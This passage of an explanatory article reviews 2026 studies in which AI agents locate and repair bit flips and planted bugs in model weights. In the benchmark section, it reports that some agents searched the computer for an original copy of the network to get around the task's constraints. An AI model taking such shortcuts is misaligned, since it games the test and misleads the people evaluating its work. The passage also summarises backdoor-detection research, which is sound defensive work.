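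Next, the engineers feed the same text to the faulty server and a healthy one, with no other requests running. The chips and software are the same, so the activations should match exactly. They do, through to the final vector. The logits also match, except that the medicine token's logit is 6 lower on the faulty server, enough to reduce a probability of 95 per cent to about 4.5. This suggests a fault in the token's output row. When the engineers compare that row in the two servers' memories, they find one weight that is about −0.8 instead of −0.05. The two values differ by a single exponent bit, which multiplies the weight by 16. The weight is therefore too low by 0.75, and it multiplies an activation of about 8, which lowers the logit by 6 and explains the whole error. Reloading the model fixes it. If the error comes back, the company should replace the card.

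If all eight servers had failed, the engineers would have run the original weights in a trusted program at higher precision. A correct answer would have pointed to the conversion or the serving software. If the original weights had failed too, the engineers would next have compared them with the checkpoint from before post-training. If that checkpoint could write the name, and the token's output row had since changed by small amounts in most of its entries, post-training would be the likely cause, as it was with the singer's name in M2.

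## Can a fault be found inside a network without a clean copy?

Researchers can often trace a large fault to one part of a network without a clean copy. It is still unclear whether the same methods would find a fault that affects only one word or fact. Finding faults this way matters most when the damage happens during training, because no clean version of the finished model exists.

### Clues in the stored numbers

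The simplest check is to look for weights that are far too large. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a test in which a language model with 27 billion weights examined a damaged copy of itself, where eight rows of one feed-forward matrix contained random values. The model compared the largest weight in each matrix with a typical one and correctly identified layer 30 as the damaged layer. The largest weight in the damaged rows was 10.1, up from 0.071. The model then limited the weights to 15 times the median size, which reduced the largest to 0.108. This removed the outliers but did not restore the original values.

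A short script might have worked as well. When Li and colleagues planted similar noise in vision models, a script that set rows of unusual size to zero recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the lost score.

Size alone can be a misleading sign of a fault, though. Most single bit flips leave a weight at an ordinary size, so it may not stand out. Healthy models can also contain very unusual weights, such as super weights, and shrinking one because it looks like an outlier could ruin a healthy model.

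Some faults leave subtler traces. Multiply the whole numbers by 1.4 and round the results, and you never get 2, 5 or 9. Aluguvelly used the same effect to detect rows of weights that a fault had rescaled. In bf16, there are 128 evenly spaced values from 1 up to 2. If a row is multiplied by a factor *g* between 1 and 2, the products between *g* and 2 are *g* times as far apart as the available values, so they skip some. The number of skipped values is about

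128(2 − g)(g − 1) / g

For a factor of 1.65, this gives 18 unused values, and the most it can give is 22. In the original matrix, which has 12,288 weights per row, no row had any unused values. On six damaged models, this check separated the rescaled rows from the others almost perfectly.

The check can't detect a row whose signs are reversed, or rows that have been swapped, because these faults leave the stored magnitudes unchanged. The AI agent in Aluguvelly's study, GPT-6 Astra, did not find swapped rows or columns unaided. When told in the prompt that columns had been swapped somewhere, the agent undid 1,531 of 1,536 swaps in one model, because the columns of the affected matrix form sixteen blocks that normally resemble one another. The same hint didn't help with a second model. Many conversion errors only move weights around, so they are likely to be hard to find.

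Aluguvelly also shows that a planted fault can be easier to find than a real one. The clean weights were bf16 numbers stored in a 32-bit file, so their last 16 bits were all zero. Calculating the faults in 32-bit arithmetic made some of those bits nonzero in the damaged weights, and the agent noticed. Its repairs raised one model's accuracy from 38.5 to 83.9 per cent. After Aluguvelly rounded the extra bits away, the damaged model gave the same answers, but the agent's repairs raised its accuracy only to 38.8 per cent. A bit flip in a bf16 file would not leave this trace, because the file has no extra bits.

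### What normal training leaves behind

Training also leaves regularities that a fault can break. Suppose the last layer of a classifier adds a constant β_k to the score of each class *k*. The gradient for β_k is p_k − y_k, the predicted probability minus the target. Both the probabilities and the targets sum to one over all classes, so the gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the constants, which normally starts near zero.

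In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the fault added 6 to one class's constant. Two of the three agents noticed that the constants summed to 6.03 and that the whole excess was in one entry, so they subtracted it. Such an excess shows where the damage is, how large it is and that training probably didn't cause it. However, the rule doesn't hold for the AdamW optimiser common in language models, because AdamW scales each weight's gradient separately.

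Many vision models also store the mean and variance that each channel had during training, for use in batch normalisation. A tester can run some images through the model and compare the new variances, v̂, with the stored ones, *v*. For layer ℓ, the difference is

d_ℓ = median over channels of |log(v̂ / v)|

The fault is probably in the first layer where d_ℓ rises well above its earlier values. Most language models store no record of what was normal in training, because their normalisation layers rescale each vector using only the numbers in that vector.

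### Reading, removing and copying activations

The methods described so far inspect the weights. Other interpretability methods trace how the network produced one wrong answer, which makes them better suited to finding localised errors.

The logit lens can show where the right answer gets lost. If the right name scores highest after layers 30 to 40 but falls far down the list after layer 41, then layer 41 has probably suppressed it. Early layers are harder to read because they don't yet represent information in a form that the output matrix can decode well. A damaged output row is a bigger problem because the lens uses the output matrix at every layer. The bad row can make the name score poorly throughout, so it may look as if the model never retrieved it.

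Another method is to switch a component off by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many texts. Suppose the right name has a logit of 10, a wrong name has 8, and one layer then lowers the right name's logit by 7. Without that layer, the model gives the right answer. The layer is therefore a cause of the error, but this could be because it has a corrupted weight or because it learned to lower that name's logit. A component may also contribute to an error even if switching it off has no effect, because later layers may compensate for its absence.

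Activation patching copies internal vectors from one run into another. With a clean copy of the model, it can locate a fault quite precisely. If the fault is in layer 14, copying in the clean model's vectors after layer 14 restores the right answer, but copying them in after layer 13 doesn't help, because layer 14 then corrupts them.

Without a clean copy, both runs must use the suspect model. The tester can take two wordings of the same question, one that works and one that fails, and copy a vector from the working run into the failing one. Let *s* be the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. The share of the difference that the copied vector restores is

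R = (s_patched − s_failing) / (s_working − s_failing)

If *s* is 4 for the working prompt, −2 for the failing prompt and 3.4 after patching, R is 5.4/6, or 90 per cent. The copied vector contains most of what separates success from failure. But the same weights produced both vectors, so the result can't show whether those weights are damaged or the model learned to treat the two wordings differently.

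*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why such methods often fail as debugging tools. Changing one internal feature may affect several behaviours, the same change may work on one input but not on a similar one, and several features may each seem to explain the same behaviour. In one example it cites, researchers used chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

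### Turning each block up and down

*BitFlipScope* automates the search for bit flips in language models. If a clean copy is available, it compares the direction of the two models' internal vectors after each block. It flags the first block where the difference is larger than in 99.9 per cent of comparisons between healthy runs. It then finds the part of that block that differs most, uses checksums to find the altered matrix, and compares that matrix with the clean version number by number to find the flipped bit.

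Without a clean copy, the method changes the strength of one block at a time. If h_ℓ is the vector entering block ℓ and F_ℓ is what the block adds, the altered model computes

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + α · F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Normally α is 1. The method tries eight values between 0.6 and 1.4 and adds up the sizes of the resulting changes in loss to get a sensitivity score, S_ℓ. It then compares each block's score with the others:

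z_ℓ = (S_ℓ − median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD is the typical distance of a score from the median. For example, if most blocks score close to 1 with a MAD of 0.1, a block that scores 4 has a *z* of about 20, which is above the usual threshold of 6.

Turning up a damaged block sharply raised the loss, and turning it down lowered the loss. Doing the same to healthy blocks changed the loss much less. This makes sense, because training would probably have weakened a healthy block already if that reduced the loss.

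The method that uses no clean copy identified the damaged block in all eight tests, four on Llama 3.2 3B and four on Llama 3.1 8B. When two blocks were damaged at once, it found the second after switching off the first. It flagged nothing in an undamaged 3B model.

The table shows accuracy on MMLU, in per cent, before the flip, after it and after switching off the damaged block.

| Model | Before | After the flip | Block switched off |
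|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61 | 3.2 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 3.9 | 56 |

With a clean copy, replacing the damaged matrix restored full accuracy in every case.

These are impressive recoveries from severe damage, but the flips were easy to find. The researchers chose them with a method for finding the most harmful bits, and the damaged models scored far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A fault that affected only one name would hardly change the loss on the 256 general questions used for the search. The tester could measure the loss on failing prompts instead, but then a healthy block that handles names might also stand out. Without a clean copy, the method also can't narrow the fault down to a particular weight. Switching off the whole block left the models 10 to 13 points below the originals, which would be far worse than getting one name wrong.

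### An agent that doesn't know what is wrong

Li and colleagues, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, tested whether an AI agent could work out the cause. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a vision model, a small set of images and up to 50 runs of the model, each on a limited number of images. The agent could edit any weight but could not train the model or see an original copy. Except in the first round, it did not know whether the model had a fault.

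The study had 183 runs, 162 with a faulty model and 21 with a sound one. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least 80 per cent of the lost score. A missed fault is one the agent did not recognise at all.

| Test | Repaired | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, agent told there is a fault | 41 of 42 | 1 |
| Image classifiers, agent not told | 14 of 24 | 4 |
| Retest of one classifier, with and without extra statistics | 12 of 24 | 4 |
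| Segmentation, first round | 15 of 15 | 0 |
| Segmentation, harder round | 11 of 18 | 0 |
| Object detection | 7 of 15 | 3 |
| Segmentation with unpublished weights | 8 of 9 | 0 |
| Segmentation with new kinds of fault | 15 of 15 | 0 |
| Total | 123 of 162 | 12 |

The agent did not change any of the 21 fault-free models. With so few models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 13 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning was riskier, lowering the accuracy of fault-free classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points.

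Whether the agent repaired the model depended mostly on its diagnosis. When the agent correctly named both the kind of fault and its location, it repaired the model in 115 of 124 cases. It succeeded in 8 of 25 cases when the diagnosis was partly correct, and in none of the 13 cases when the diagnosis was wrong.

To test whether the task needed an agent, Li and colleagues wrote a script that checked for each kind of fault they had already used. It repaired 30 of 48 models, compared with 33 for the agent. On five new kinds of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models, while the unchanged script repaired only four. For example, the agent recognised a reversed sign because one layer's average input was the negative of the stored value while the variance matched. The researchers acknowledge that this second comparison favoured the agent, because they deliberately chose faults that the script didn't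 cover. An agent is therefore worth using instead of a script mainly when nobody has anticipated the fault.

Diagnosis or repair tended to fail under three conditions:

- The model had no reliable record of its normal activations. All 12 missed faults were in such models. Nine were in a Vision Transformer, which stores no such statistics, and three in a detector whose stored statistics did not match its own activations. When the researchers gave the agent reference statistics for the Vision Transformer, it repaired 8 of 12 faulty models and missed none. Without them, it repaired four and missed four.
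- The agent could not work out how to reverse the fault. It could find a layer with scrambled channels, for instance, but often not the right order for 256 channels.
- A large fault hid a small one. After the agent repaired the first, it tended to attribute the remaining loss to chance or to the images. In one combination of two faults, none of 12 runs on two of the models found the smaller fault.

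Missing statistics are the most serious of these problems for language models, most of which, like the Vision Transformer, don't store any. The agent didn't always need them, though. In one test, the researchers reversed the kernels in six layers and recalculated all the stored statistics to match the faulty model. The agent still repaired all three models, because the patterns in the reversed kernels ran the opposite way to those in other layers, but it used almost all its 50 runs.

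### Bugs that hide one another

Faro and colleagues made the faults much harder to see. In their benchmark, published in November 2026, AI agents planted two or three bugs in each of 42 public networks for language, images, sound and other data. The bugs reorder or change the signs of at most 3 per cent of the weights, and the weights still look statistically normal. Undoing any one bug recovers less than 20 per cent of the lost performance, and workarounds such as deleting the damaged part recover less than half.

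Agents based on 19 models then had 25 minutes and 50 runs to repair each network, without training it. They knew its score and the original network's score, but were told that the second score came from a different network with the same design. Recovery is the share of the gap between the two scores that the agent closes. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 71 to 12 per cent and the agent raises it to 49, recovery is 37/59, or 63 per cent.

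OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80 per cent of the lost performance on average and solved 30 or 31 of the 42 problems, depending on the trial. GPT-6.2 Sol came next with 49 per cent, and most of the other models recovered between 10 and 38 per cent. These abilities are improving quickly. None of the tested models released before September 2026 solved more than one problem.

Most agents found the bugs but failed to fix them. Thirteen of the 19 models edited a modified weight or correctly named a modified layer in at least two thirds of their trials. They often undid a correct edit, and in 85 per cent of those cases the edit had not improved the score. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both found the first bug in a text classifier. Fable dropped the fix because the score did not change, but Astra kept it because the repaired layers resembled the healthy ones, and went on to solve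 the problem.

Finding the bugs was easier than these figures suggest, because some problems had many modified layers. When GPT-6.2 Astra named a specific layer, that layer had been modified 85 per cent of the time, but a random guess among similar layers would have been right 60 per cent of the time.

The four best models were among those that relied most on two kinds of test. They switched components off to check them for a bug, and they compared the network before and after an edit on the same examples so that noise wouldn't hide a small gain. More time also helped. The table gives average recovery, in per cent, on nine of the problems.

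| Model | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 11 | 25 | 83 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 28 | 50 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 27 | 58 |

Agents based on six of the models searched the computer for an original copy of the network, but there was none. The trials in which they searched went worse than the same models' other trials. The agents seem to have started searching once their own diagnosis had stalled.

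Real faults may be easier to find in one respect, because undoing a single flipped bit restores the model completely and so improves the score at once. A conversion error repeated in every layer would be more like these bugs, since correcting one layer might barely help. If the model fails only on one rare word, even a perfect repair won't noticeably change its score on a general test, so the tester has to judge each edit on prompts that fail.

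### Why the location doesn't reveal the origin

All these methods examine the network as it is now. Its output depends on its weights and input, not on how the weights were produced. If training and a disk error could each produce the same weights, testing the network would not show which one had. A tester has to judge which is more likely, and this takes evidence about training, the file or the machine.

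A weight of 10^38 among neighbours below 1 is easy to recognise as a fault, because training would hardly ever produce it. Less extreme values are harder to judge. If normal training produced a certain unusual value once in every billion weights, a fault-free model the size of M2 would contain about 230 such weights.

Learned behaviour can also make weights look abnormal. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to read the weights of tiny networks and answer questions about oddities in them. They then tested it on networks with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular token triggers. These networks had learned the backdoors in training, and none of their weights were corrupt. The language model's own training had included no backdoors, but it detected the standard type with an AUC of 0.93.

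The method also raises many false alarms. At the setting that caught 94 per cent of the standard backdoors, it flagged 20 per cent of the clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, only about one alarm in 22 would be real. A formula based on weight statistics did slightly better on the standard backdoors, but on much weaker ones it was no better than guessing, while the language model still scored 0.77.

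A successful repair doesn't show that the fault was found either, because training can improve a model's answers without restoring its original weights. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) planted faults in five language models and measured how close each repair came to the original weights, where 0 means exact restoration and 1 means no closer than the damaged model. Direct edits to the weights scored between 0.06 and 0.49. Fine-tuning with LoRA scored between 1.01 and 1.40, so it moved the weights further from the originals. In Aluguvelly's tests, ordinary training of the damaged matrix raised accuracy by 36 points, compared with 20 for an agent with a useful hint, but brought the matrix no closer to its original values.

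A tester who found a bit flip that restored the singer's name in M2 might wrongly conclude that it had reversed the original damage. The output row for "Jiaqi" has 3,072 weights, so in bf16 there are 49,152 ways to flip one bit in it. No bit flip caused the failure, but some of these flips would probably raise the token's logit enough to bring the name back.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested AI agents on a related distinction, whether a network has a skill that something is blocking or never learned the skill. The three Claude models did about as well as random guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol scored lower still, although it was the best of the five models at reading what a network does from its weights. The researchers did not test GPT-6.2 Astra.

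### From planted faults to real ones

Size is one reason for caution about these results. The largest network in Faro and colleagues' benchmark has 230 million weights, and M2 has a thousand times as many. The benchmark's bugs could affect up to 3 per cent of a network's weights, or nearly seven million in the largest network, while a single flipped bit changes only one weight. Some of the other studies used larger models, but their results were less encouraging or the faults were cruder. The 27-billion-weight model located rows of huge random values, and *BitFlipScope* dealt with flips that destroyed the model. WeightBench includes language models with up to 7 billion weights, and Marasini and colleagues found that agents could not yet repair them without harming other abilities.

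Planted faults are also simpler than many real ones. Most of those in the Nanyang study and in Faro and colleagues' benchmark rearrange weights or change their signs, so the agent can reverse them exactly once it understands them. Such faults are a reasonable model of a conversion error but a poor model of a faulty chip that added small errors over thousands of training steps, because that damage has no simple operation to reverse.

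Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, provide some evidence on less tidy damage. They tested GPT-6 Astra on 210 kinds of task with small networks. It passed all 448 tests in which the weights alone determine the right answer, and 108 of 121 tests that asked what was wrong with a damaged network. It did much worse when the researchers judged its repairs on real data it hadn't seen, passing only 25 of 79 tests. In one group of tasks, it had to undo further training on wrongly labelled photographs, which leaves a learned fault spread over whole layers. It passed 20 of 70 tests on the harder versions of these tasks.

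Newer models may soon avoid these failures. On 30 tests of tasks chosen because GPT-6 Astra had done badly on them, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29 and GPT-6 Astra passed 13. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the only one of eight models to succeed at the repair after wrong labelling.

The planted faults differ most from a localised error in how much they harm the model. They usually lowered an overall score, and most of the methods used that score to find the fault or check the repair. In the Nanyang study, the agent missed several faults that lowered the score by only one to three points, because a loss that small could have been chance on a few hundred images. A fault confined to one name in a million tokens would change the score far less.

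A more relevant experiment would damage one output row or one expert in a large language model and give the agent only a few failing prompts. Other models in the test would fail on the same prompts because of their training. The agent would have to locate the cause of the failures and say whether it came from damage or training. None of these studies combines those conditions, so we can't infer from them how often an agent would get both answers right.
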